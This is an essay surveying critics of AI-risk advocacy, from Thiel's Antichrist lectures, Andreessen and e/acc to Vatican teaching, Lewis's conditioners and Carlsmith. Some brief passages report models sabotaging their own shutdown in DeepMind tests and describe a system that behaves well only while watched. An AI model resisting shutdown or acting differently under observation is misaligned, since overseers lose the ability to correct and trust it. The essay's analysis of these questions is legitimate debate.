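Goertzel, Hanson and Kurzweil think Yudkowsky is wrong about AI. Peter Thiel has gone further and linked him to the Antichrist, the figure whose rise begins the end times in Christian prophecy. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, used to fund Yudkowsky's work. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which quotes a book on the AI industry, he began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005. A year later, Thiel and Yudkowsky joined Kurzweil in creating the Singularity Summit at Stanford.

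Thiel gave four closed lectures on the Antichrist in September and October 2025, and recordings leaked. In the first, he said that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist, but that today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they want a world government to stop science.

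Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. They say that people have feared every new technology, that fear of AI helps big companies and regulators, and that stopping AI would take a world government. They also say that AI is the only source of progress left, and that anyone who wants to halt its development has joined technology's enemies. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

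### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was already making the last of these claims in 2015, years before ChatGPT. It used to give an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, for the worst anti-technology ideas. That December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, along with campaigners against killer robots and genetically modified food, and states that limited automatic licence-plate readers. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) listed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as examples of the alarmists.

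On 19 January 2016 ITIF (2016) gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the alarmists, "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had won with 27% of a public vote. It named Musk and Hawking but not Gates. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite, but that both had given "aid and comfort" to people who were. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* notes that the previous year's award had gone to states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

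Atkinson feared that frightening stories would discourage investment in AI, but Musk's fear led to more of it. Ten days before ITIF named its nominees, Musk and others announced OpenAI, whose chatbot later drew enormous sums into the field.

The label also groups together very different objections. Someone can oppose licence-plate readers because he dislikes government surveillance, without objecting to cameras. Even the original Luddites, according to a 2023 Fortune article, were skilled users of textile technology who objected to how industrialists were using it to destroy their way of life.

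### Whether people have feared every technology

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that every important technology, including electric lighting, cars and radio, had set off a moral panic. He recommended the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* goes further, calling fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a 1964 prediction of an age of famine. Yudkowsky knows this history, since he grew up reading Pournelle's answer to such predictions.

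Andreessen admits that a panic can exaggerate a legitimate concern. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay line by line, asked whether anybody had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where those people were in the archive. One person who did was the physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Motorists went on using it for decades, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. A collection of foolish fears doesn't show how often fears are foolish, and as Elmore argued, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

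A more important difference between AI and electric light is who fears them. Andreessen concedes that some believers in killer AI are "actual innovators of the technology", whereas the people who feared electric light were mostly not its inventors. He explains their fear with John von Neumann's remark about the guilt-stricken Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess to a sin to claim credit for it. Yudkowsky saw this danger in 2008, when he refused to call himself a villain because doing so would confirm his own importance. Vanity may explain some of the confessions, but it doesn't show that the fears are wrong.

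Andreessen also denies the danger directly, arguing that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it pursues checkmate well enough to beat any human player. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen had earlier promised AI tutors of infinite patience and compassion, and treated AI as mere code only when someone suggested it might also have vices.

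His demand for a testable hypothesis is more serious. He asks what result would show that believers in the danger are wrong, and says they mostly reply that nobody can prove the catastrophe won't happen. No safe experiment can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test some steps in the argument, and the results don't always favour the pessimists. When DeepMind's researchers gave models clearer instructions, the models stopped sabotaging their own shutdown. Yudkowsky and his allies would be more persuasive if they said in advance which findings would make them lower their estimates of the risk.

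### Who profits from fear of AI

Andreessen uses an idea from economics to explain why people demand rules for AI. During Prohibition, "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because they made money from illegal sales. He thinks AI has Baptists too, and that its bootleggers are chief executives hoping for rules that keep out start-ups and free, open models. He also counts some paid safety researchers as bootleggers. In his account the bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to stop banks from being too big to fail. He says the same banks are now much larger.

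Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen questions other people's motives without mentioning that his own firm makes money if AI spreads quickly. But conflicts of interest on both sides don't cancel out, and the bootlegger theory is worth applying to particular rules. A licence that costs ten million dollars in paperwork would hardly bother OpenAI and could ruin a small competitor. A cap on the computing power used in training would instead restrict the richest companies, because only they train above it. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit the large training runs on which those companies depend, so a bootlegger would have little reason to support it.

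Andreessen's suspicion has more force against the softer proposals of September 2026. Amodei's suggestion that companies coordinate the pace of progress would have competitors agree on how quickly to improve their products, and competition lawyers are normally hostile to such agreements. He may sincerely want this for safety and still benefit from it. Outside evaluators would help to distinguish safety reasons from commercial ones, if the companies didn't choose them.

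### The physics of e/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke mocking effective altruism, which funds much of the work on AI risk. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, one of e/acc's founders says they chose the name to "troll" the altruists. He used the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started the AI chip company Extropic.

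The founders' argument against AI safety, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), starts from a theory that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. They treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this, and want to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. The reader is right that a tendency in physics is not in itself a reason to want its outcome.

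The notes are more useful on the subject of control. The founders say that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, and that if the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed, everyone below them suffers. They prefer markets that try many things at once, and cite the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If half of a population has 1.0 surviving offspring each and half has 1.2, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in one generation. If they all have 1.1, the average doesn't change.

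But selection improves a population by replacing failures with successes. Wood told More that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Running more experiments also makes such a failure more likely. The founders' argument supports broad freedom for technologies whose failures stay local, a freedom the advocates of the exception already want.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the real disagreement is whether markets make AI safe by themselves. Customers punish products that misbehave in front of them, but they can't punish a system for what it would do once it was powerful. A system that behaved well only while people were watching would sell as well as one that always behaved well.

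The notes also undermine the charge of betrayal, because they set out a programme that a transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years never promised to support. They declare no special loyalty to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism", and predict that intelligence will move into other materials before it spreads to the stars. They dismiss the risk that unconscious machines will replace conscious ones, on the grounds that consciousness would give an advantage in capturing energy. Yet plants capture far more of the Sun's energy than people do, apparently without being conscious.

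Andreessen names both founders among his "patron saints" but says machines work for humans. On that point he is closer to Yudkowsky than to them.

### World government

According to Andreessen, stopping AI would require a world government that monitored all computers, and a society under it wouldn't be worth protecting. AI isn't a rare material like plutonium, he writes, but "math and code", which anybody can learn from free courses. Thiel gives the worry a religious form. In his lectures he predicted that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and win power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. (Commentators usually take Paul to mean that people will feel safe just before disaster strikes, which would suit Yudkowsky better.)

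Other opponents of a halt reject Andreessen's picture of AI as something anyone can make. In *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 essay against pausing AI, Anton Leicht writes that the most advanced systems depend on an extremely complex supply chain that ends in huge data centres. He thinks governments could shut it down, at great cost. They could do so without monitoring every laptop, although Yudkowsky and Soares's eight-chip limit would require inspections well beyond data centres.

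Yudkowsky answers Thiel's charge by calling for governments to stop the race "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously", as quoted in Gizmodo. Existing treaties restrict dangerous weapons without a world government. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visit civilian reactors in countries that keep their own governments and armies, and a separate body checks that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons.

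These precedents also show why Thiel is worried. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb anyway. The world has survived several such failures, but Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't survive one unauthorised superintelligence, so his treaty has to work better than any of these did. That would require stronger inspections and quicker punishment, which would bring the treaty closer to what Thiel describes. Thiel's complaint about stopping science best fits the proposed ban on publishing research into more efficient training.

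Bostrom gave Thiel some grounds too. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he discussed global governance and very intrusive surveillance as possible ways to survive an easily made weapon of mass destruction, though he didn't recommend setting them up now. Accelerationists have an awkward ancestor in Bertrand Russell, one of Andreessen's patron saints, who spent years arguing that only a world government could prevent nuclear war.

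The advocates can't dismiss permanent tyranny as a lesser problem, because it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Andreessen says that the Chinese government wants to use AI to control its population. His greatest fear is that China will lead the world in AI, and his solution is for the West to win. But racing doesn't remove the danger. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can control a superintelligence built with present methods, it makes no difference who builds the first one. If he is wrong, whoever controls it would have better surveillance tools than any government has had.

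### AI as the last source of progress

Thiel has long argued that progress outside computing has nearly stopped, and that without AI "there's just nothing going on". He blames regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says the rest of the world copies. He also thinks that without growth people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and end up under authoritarian rule. He takes apocalyptic fears about AI seriously but considers stagnation more dangerous.

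However, Thiel also guesses that AI is about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and he isn't sure it will end the stagnation. On that estimate, halting stronger systems would lose something valuable, but not humanity's only defense against tyranny. The argument is much stronger coming from Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth tenfold.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) argues more broadly that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, because population growth and natural resources have limits. He expects AI to cure diseases and prevent accidents, and calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was blocked would have prevented them. A response in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. To some extent Yudkowsky did, since he was ready to give up his exemption for biological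 AI if a treaty required it.

The advocates therefore have to accept that a halt could lead to deaths, as the calculations about delay show, but it doesn't follow that a halt is murder. A doctor who withholds a drug because she has good reason to think it would kill all her patients isn't a murderer, even if she turns out to be wrong. And if Andreessen wants to hold people responsible for deaths they could have foreseen, he has to include the deaths that AI built in a hurry might cause.

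His manifesto also undercuts the idea that AI is the only source of progress left. He calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy, which Americans could start building again whenever they decided to, and expects fusion to follow. Yudkowsky's complaints about slow drug approval resemble Thiel's. Someone who thinks regulators have blocked everything except AI has a good reason to unblock the rest, and most people who make an exception for AI would support that.

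### The list of enemies

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He lists its names, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "de-growth" and "Precautionary Principle". According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list.

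The concept of existential risk doesn't belong with de-growth, because Bostrom's definition also covers permanent stagnation, which Andreessen calls the enemy. Within months of Thiel's lectures, Bostrom published a paper comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery, and some readers took it as a defence of accelerationism.

Andreessen is fairer when he includes the precautionary principle, since a halt is precautionary in form. He says the principle was invented to stop nuclear power, but it came out of German environmental law in the 1970s, where air pollution was a main concern. Opponents of nuclear power later used it.

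Accelerationists often bring up nuclear power, and the e/acc founders' debate on the podcast Moment of Zen had a segment on whether people will "botch AI like we botched nuclear". It is a good example for them because most people in AI safety who have an opinion on the subject seem to think the campaign against nuclear power was a mistake, and one of them used it as a warning.

### Richard Ngo's warning about environmentalism

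Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then working at OpenAI, joined an online debate in 2023 about whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. He described two futures for AI safety, admitting that he exaggerated both. In one, the field becomes the community that understands AI best, like the early computer hackers, so that competent people are available when the public demands regulation. In the other, the field resembles environmentalism, with a wider following and fewer experts.

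He wrote that environmentalists often block some of the most valuable responses to climate change, including nuclear energy, and that safety campaigners might likewise block research on understanding and supervising AI for fear that it would speed up AI or help people misuse it. As an example, he cited a critic in the same debate who worried that research into the inner workings of models would let companies look safer than they were. He also said that somebody had called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

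One reader replied that the comparison favored environmentalists, who have won national laws and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Experts who stay out of politics, the reader argued, might make small advances too slowly and draw talented people into building stronger AI along the way. Ngo accepted that climate campaigners had raised money well, but doubted that safety research could use money so easily, since its goals are harder to measure. Another reader objected that people could adopt the campaigners' true beliefs and reject the false ones.

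A careful individual can easily keep the exception for AI narrow, but a movement will find it hard. People joined the campaign against nuclear power because of weapons tests, accidents and waste, and some of those fears were reasonable. Many of its members eventually opposed all reactors, whatever the design. The exception for AI could widen in the same way if supporters learned that AI is bad without learning why. Rob Miles's advice to avoid arguments that would also have applied to the internet is a sensible precaution against this.

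### The data-centre moratorium

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht wrote his essay a week later and addressed it to people who care mainly about catastrophe. He says support for such a bill comes from the populist left and right, who worry about jobs, energy, wealth and the power of technology companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sympathised with the sponsors' concerns, but moderate Democrats called the idea "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

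If the coalition did win, Leicht expects people worried about extinction to have little say, because every other group in it has more voters and better lobbyists. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries and would put off the difficult part, an international treaty. Only the United States would halt, and computing power, money and talent would move to countries whose governments American voters cannot influence. Andreessen's theory about Baptists and bootleggers leads to the same conclusion, except that in his version monopolists, rather than populists, use the sincere believers as cover.

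The moratorium also fits the exception for AI poorly. It would stop data centres meant for medical research as well as those meant for superintelligence, and it wouldn't by itself stop companies from training stronger models in the buildings they already have. MIRI's draft treaty limits that training and lets people keep using existing systems, so a technological optimist could support the treaty and vote against the bill.

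Leicht's claim that a second-best pause is the worst outcome isn't fully convincing. He says that democracies control most of the supply chain and nobody can build advanced AI without enormous infrastructure. If so, a rival would need years to replace what the United States had stopped, especially if it couldn't buy American chips. Those years would be worth having if researchers and diplomats used them well. Leicht answers that supply chains eventually move, and a new industry might develop in countries with no interest in safety. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how soon somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence and how likely it would be to kill people.

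He also predicted that the radical campaign wouldn't help moderates, because no moderates were proposing a gentler version of a pause. In September Amodei and Altman both proposed one when they called for pacing the most advanced AI. The proposal came from the industry rather than Congress, and the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to prompt it than the campaigners did.

Leicht would rather begin with transparency rules, safety reports and whistleblower protections, then create a market for independent audits, and intervene further only where the audits find a problem. Yudkowsky could support all of these measures, but they let companies keep building stronger models in the meantime, and he thinks those models will kill everyone. If he turns to the populists instead, he will sometimes have to oppose measures his allies like, such as a ban on AI in hospitals. Otherwise he will have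 trouble convincing Thiel that he objects to only one technology.

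## Religious and humanist critics who call aligned superintelligence hubris

Thiel thinks Yudkowsky has turned against technology, but many religious and humanist critics think Yudkowsky still wants far too much of it, because he hopes people will build a superintelligence once they know how to make it safe. These critics would object even if the alignment problem were solved and the machine cured diseases and harmed nobody. Some say that people would treat it as a god, or that a life without limits would no longer be a human one. Others fear that whoever chose its goals would rule everyone born afterwards. Their position is therefore close to the transgression view, which holds that building such a machine is wrong in itself.

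### The Vatican on AI as an idol

In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, two Vatican departments set out Catholic teaching on AI. They begin by praising technological progress as part of God's plan, and they describe people who develop science and technology as working with God to perfect creation.

Religious critics object to a superhuman machine because people might worship it. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. AI does speak, or seems to, so the Vatican expects it to be more seductive than a statue. The Vatican warns that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves risk "creating a substitute for God". Because people made the machine, they would really be worshipping themselves, and would become slaves to their own work.

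Better engineering makes the danger of idolatry worse. Few people would revere a machine that made frequent mistakes, but one that was always kind and nearly always right would be very easy to obey. Atheists can share much of this worry without believing in idolatry, since people who hand every hard decision to a machine may lose the ability to decide for themselves, even if each decision turns out well. Yudkowsky could answer that a machine following humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would leave people to run their own lives if that is what they would wisely want. The Vatican would probably reply that people should work out for themselves what they wisely want.

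The Vatican also criticises transhumanists in a footnote. It says that transhumanists want to overcome the body's limits, while "posthumanists" expect technology to change people so much that they may no longer be human. It accuses both of treating the body as an obstacle, and holds that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul. The accusation fits people who want to copy their brains into computers, but it fits Yudkowsky's hope of saving a 95-year-old with gene therapy less well, because that treatment is meant to keep the body healthy for longer.

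The Vatican says researchers' fears of human extinction from AI deserve serious attention, but it considers misuse by malicious people more immediate and pressing. It links the extinction risk mainly to autonomous weapons, not to a machine that resists correction. One reason may be its view that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be imitating the functions of a mind. A writer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal reads the Vatican's note as an attempt to calm both hopes and fears about human-level AI.

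Advocates of the exception don't need to settle whether AI can think, because a machine could outmanoeuvre people without understanding anything in the Vatican's sense. The Vatican's distinction therefore doesn't rule out dangerous AI, even if it shows that AI will never be a person.

### Benanti's two conditions

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches moral philosophy in Rome and advises the Vatican on AI, takes the danger of superintelligence more seriously. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he argues that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He thinks it would be morally unacceptable to build systems that nobody can control, or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He would never let a machine decide to kill someone or take away their liberty, and he wants people to have a right to live free of AI. He says nobody should develop superintelligence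 without clear public consent and a scientific consensus that it can be made safe and controllable.

Those conditions imply that a superintelligence could be acceptable one day, but his rule about tools and masters may not allow it. A machine that always obeyed would be a tool in the ordinary sense, but if its advice were always better than anyone else's, a government that ignored it would look reckless. People could end up always following its advice while formally remaining in charge. Benanti wants scientists to certify that a machine is controllable, but they might do so without settling whether anyone would still use the controls.

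One reader of his essay agreed with its spirit but pointed out that even if people have souls, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we can't conclude that machines will be limited by not having them. Another thought Benanti's view that AI systems must never have rights condemned any future artificial beings to slavery before anyone had investigated what they were. Benanti argues that only those capable of duties and moral reflection should have rights, a standard that would also exclude babies unless he makes an exception for them.

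### Babel, the golem and human limits

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole Church. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican announced it ten days later in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which gives its subject as the safeguarding of the human person.

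Leo treats AI as a valuable tool but criticizes the stories people tell about where technology is taking them. One passage is headed "Underlying narratives: transhumanism and posthumanism". Another heading, "The limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person", puts human limits beside human greatness, whereas transhumanists usually expect people to become greater by overcoming their limits.

He also uses the image of Babel, which suits a critic of aligned superintelligence better than Frankenstein does. In Genesis, God intervenes because the builders are succeeding, and says that nothing they propose will be impossible for them. The tower doesn't collapse and nobody faults its construction, so an engineer can't answer the story by promising to build more carefully. The builders wanted to make a name for themselves, and better construction would only have helped them build higher.

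The Pope engaged with the AI industry. Colsy (2026) reported in the Catholic Herald that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation.

A thirteenth-century Jewish text, retold by the historian Gershom Scholem, separates the two kinds of objection even more clearly. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man out of earth, with the Hebrew words for "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off one letter with a knife, which changes the words to "God is dead". When Jeremiah protests, the man tells him about an architect who taught two others his trade. Once they could do the work, they undercut his prices, and people stopped honouring him. In the same way, the man says, people who see what Jeremiah has made will forget who made Jeremiah. The man then explains how he can be unmade, and Jeremiah unmakes him. The moral is that people should study how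 to make such a creature, but only to understand God's power, and should never make one.

This golem is about as well aligned as anyone could ask. He harms nobody, tells his makers the truth and helps them shut him down, yet they still shouldn't have made him. But the Talmud, part of the same tradition, reports without blame that the sage Rava made a man and sent him to a colleague, who returned the man to dust when he couldn't speak.

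The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who has become an Orthodox Christian, objects to far more than AI. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" for the union of technology, money and state power that he thinks has for centuries been cutting people off from what he calls past, people, place and prayer. He sees AI as the latest stage of this process, and takes seriously the idea that something spiritual may be entering the world through it. He recommends that people set their own limits on which technologies they use, as ascetics do with food and comfort.

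A treaty against superintelligence would not address most of Kingsnorth's complaint. He doesn't make an exception for AI, which is one of many things he objects to. A technological optimist can answer that roughly four in ten children died before they were five in 1800, and that fewer than one in twenty do now, largely thanks to the civilisation he condemns. Kingsnorth can accept this and still be right that people have lost something, but he has to explain how they could have kept the vaccines without the factories, laboratories and states that delivered them.

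### Believers who want to become like God

Some religious people do not think that imitating God is hubris. Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Mormons believe that people can become like God, and Cannon thinks technology should be one of the means. In his reading, the sin in the old stories is wanting to raise yourself above everyone else, while people who try to raise one another are doing what God does.

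Cannon also gives a reason to expect superhuman beings to be kind, which he calls the New God Argument. By the time humanity became superhuman, its power to destroy would have grown enormously. A species with that much power and no more compassion than ours would probably have destroyed itself first. So if our descendants do become superhuman, they are likely to be more compassionate than we are.

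Cannon's reasoning resembles the observation that old racing drivers tend to be careful, which tells us something about the drivers who survive but very little about whether a particular driver will. A machine with dangerous goals could prevent humanity from getting that far. A civilisation might also survive its own weapons through strict control instead of compassion. Cannon treats humanity's survival as something to trust in and work for, not as a prediction, which makes his argument more modest but less useful for deciding whether to build anything.

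Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, belonged to the same church as Kingsnorth but was further from him in outlook than most atheists are. He taught that humanity's common task was to use science to bring all its dead ancestors back to life, which he thought Christians owed their parents. If two devout members of one church can disagree this much about human limits, their faith alone doesn't settle what counts as overreaching. Much depends on whether they see death as an enemy to fight or a boundary to accept, and Christians have held both views.

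### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis, a Christian, made an argument in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that doesn't depend on belief in God. He thought that "man's conquest of nature" means some people gaining power over others, and wrote that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well." A state can use aeroplanes to bomb people as well as to transport them, and people who control broadcasting can use it for propaganda.

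Each generation has some of this power over later ones, because it shapes the world they live in and influences what they value. Lewis imagined a generation, perhaps in the hundredth century, that learned to shape human nature itself and could decide what all its descendants would want. Within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom he called the conditioners, would hold the power. Later people might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have determined how they used them.

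Parents and teachers have always tried to influence the young, but Lewis thought the conditioners would be different. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, that binds teachers as much as pupils. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country passes on what he takes to be the truth, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, is more like a poultry-keeper. The conditioners would regard morality as another thing to manufacture, and would have only their own impulses to guide them.

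Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, applies Lewis's argument to AI in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of ten essays. He thinks Lewis's conditioners look much like the programmers in Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI. The programmers might be the first people able to set the values of the future, and most of them don't believe in a Tao. If Lewis is right, an aligned superintelligence would be the perfect instrument for conditioners, and it would be dangerous because it did what they wanted.

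Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition to prevent a few people from choosing the future for everyone else. Carlsmith points out that it only moves this power from a few members of the present generation to all of them. If 8 billion people are alive when the machine starts and 100 billion are born later, even a perfectly equal vote among the living would let about 7% of the people affected choose for the rest.

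### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but rejects most of Lewis's argument. He points out that Lewis gives no advice to people who find that there is no objective moral law. Saying that everyone would be a tyrant without one doesn't show that one exists. If there is no such law, pretending otherwise would free nobody and might make a tyrant harder to correct.

Lewis's standard also condemns far more than he intended. Small children don't yet have settled values for a parent to respect, so any parent who teaches sharing is shaping a child who never agreed to it. If there is no Tao, Lewis would have to call every such parent a poultry-keeper, along with every friend or artist who changes somebody's mind. Carlsmith thinks ordinary norms can distinguish these cases by whether people understand what is happening, consent to it and can leave. He would be happy for someone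 to change his moral views with a thought experiment, but very unhappy if they did it by adjusting his neurons.

His most original point is about people who don't exist yet. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to be alive. If you choose Bob, you have influenced the future's values, but you haven't broken into Alice's house and rewired her brain, because she never existed. Most of our influence on distant generations is of this kind, because our choices change which people are born.

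Carlsmith also denies that Bob would be a slave. If you created Bob knowing that he would use a machine that can make either joy or paperclips to make joy, nobody would be forcing him to choose joy. He could think for as long as he liked, and he would choose according to what he loves, as everybody else does. Everyone's character has causes, and Carlsmith doesn't see why a person is less free because one of those causes was somebody's intention. Philosophers call this view compatibilism, because it makes freedom compatible with having a cause.

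This answers the charge of slavery better than it answers the complaint about power. A dictator could fill the future with copies of himself who are loyal to his regime and glad to exist. Nobody would have rewired them, and they would choose freely in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith mentions this case and agrees that it would be tyranny. So the difference between Alice and Bob can't be enough to make a choice about the future legitimate, and he doesn't fully explain what would be enough.

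The example also fits existing AI badly, because developers adjust a network repeatedly rather than creating Bob in one step. If at some stage the network has goals of its own and doesn't want to lose them, further training starts to resemble rewiring Alice. Carlsmith thinks this could be justified in self-defence. He would fire a dart that permanently made a Nazi kind if that were the only way to stop the Nazi from shooting five children. But he wouldn't fire it at a neighbour who peacefully stacks paperclips in her garden, even though her values are just as strange to him. By that standard, developers may make an AI respect people's lives, but would need a further reason to make it want exactly what they want.

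One reader of the essay suggested that each generation should be able to undo what earlier ones decided, but not to take that power away from the next. An AI could protect this arrangement. The arrangement would meet much of Lewis's concern, although the people who set it up would still be imposing one rule on everyone who came after them.

Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates need the critics' warning. In his view, Yudkowsky distrusts both nature and mere intelligence, an attitude Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", and someone who trusts neither will be tempted to control everything. Carlsmith sympathizes with much of Yudkowsky's outlook and doubts that objective moral truths exist, but he wants more room for tolerance, respect for boundaries and a willingness to leave things alone. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible choice about its future.

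### Whether leaving nature alone is neutral

People who refuse to steer the future leave it to other people or to nature. Carlsmith points out that nature produced smallpox, cancer and dementia. He admits that a blind process can't oppress anyone, because oppression needs an agent, but its victims still die. He adds that humans are part of nature too, so a choice isn't unnatural just because a person made it.

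The Vatican can agree that leaving disease in place is a choice, since the Church runs hospitals and supports medical research. Health workers wiped out smallpox by 1980 without making anyone master of the species, so a critic can welcome the end of smallpox and still oppose superintelligence. The argument is harder for such a critic to answer if superintelligence would cure in a decade what ordinary medicine would take centuries to cure, because the critic would then have to justify refusing a safe machine that could save tens of millions of people a year.

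A halt would delay any cures that superintelligence might bring, and its advocates have to justify that delay only while the machine is dangerous. Someone who thinks that building it would always be wrong has to justify giving up those cures permanently. Religious believers may have an answer that Yudkowsky doesn't, because many of them don't think that death is the end, or the worst thing that can happen to a person. They can consistently accept earlier deaths to avoid a way of life they consider idolatrous. That is much harder to justify to a dying person who doesn't share their faith and would take the cure.

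### Critics of the techno-utopian approach

Some secular critics object to the picture of the future that made the advocates care about AI. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, described a "techno-utopian approach" that they thought dominated their field. It combines transhumanism with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of happiness. They argued that only a small, unrepresentative group holds this combination of views, and that it shouldn't define catastrophe for everyone else.

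Their criticism bears on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes losing most of humanity's potential. If people lived contentedly on Earth for a million years, with good medicine and no superintelligence, Kingsnorth would call that a triumph, and so would many people who have never thought about the subject. Someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy with happy minds might call it a catastrophe, because nearly all of the possible happiness would be missing. The two sides would mean different things by "safe".

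Cremer and Kemp also complained that their colleagues treated technological progress as unstoppable and so paid too little attention to stopping dangerous technologies. They made this criticism before Yudkowsky first asked governments for a halt, in 2023. They also recommended more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take, whereas the halt MIRI proposes could end without public agreement.

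Google forced out the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published "The TESCREAL bundle". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the quest for AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its promises of utopia distract from the harm AI companies are already doing to workers and communities.

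Gebru and Torres are partly right about the history. Julian Huxley, who helped to give transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But a belief's bad origins can't show that it is false, and neither can Yudkowsky's feelings about death. Their label, TESCREAL, also groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to forbid it. Gebru and Torres can defend this grouping on historical grounds, since some of the people who heard Yudkowsky's warnings went on to found AI companies.

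Gebru and Torres make a better argument about engineering. To test a product, engineers state what it is for and under what conditions it should work. Nobody can do that for a system meant to do everything, so they think AGI is unsafe by its nature and would rather people built systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. This is close to Miles's view that most narrow AI is good, and to Russell's demand for designs whose safety can be shown. But Gebru and Torres don't worry that a machine might wipe out humanity, an idea they regard as part of the mythology.

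Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, doubts that aligned superintelligence would ever work as intended. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, which reduces every problem to a technical one and promises an escape from death. He argues that its followers mistake science fiction for a forecast, and that no exponential trend lasts. He has a point about limits, since humanity's energy use would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years if it grew by 2.3% a year.

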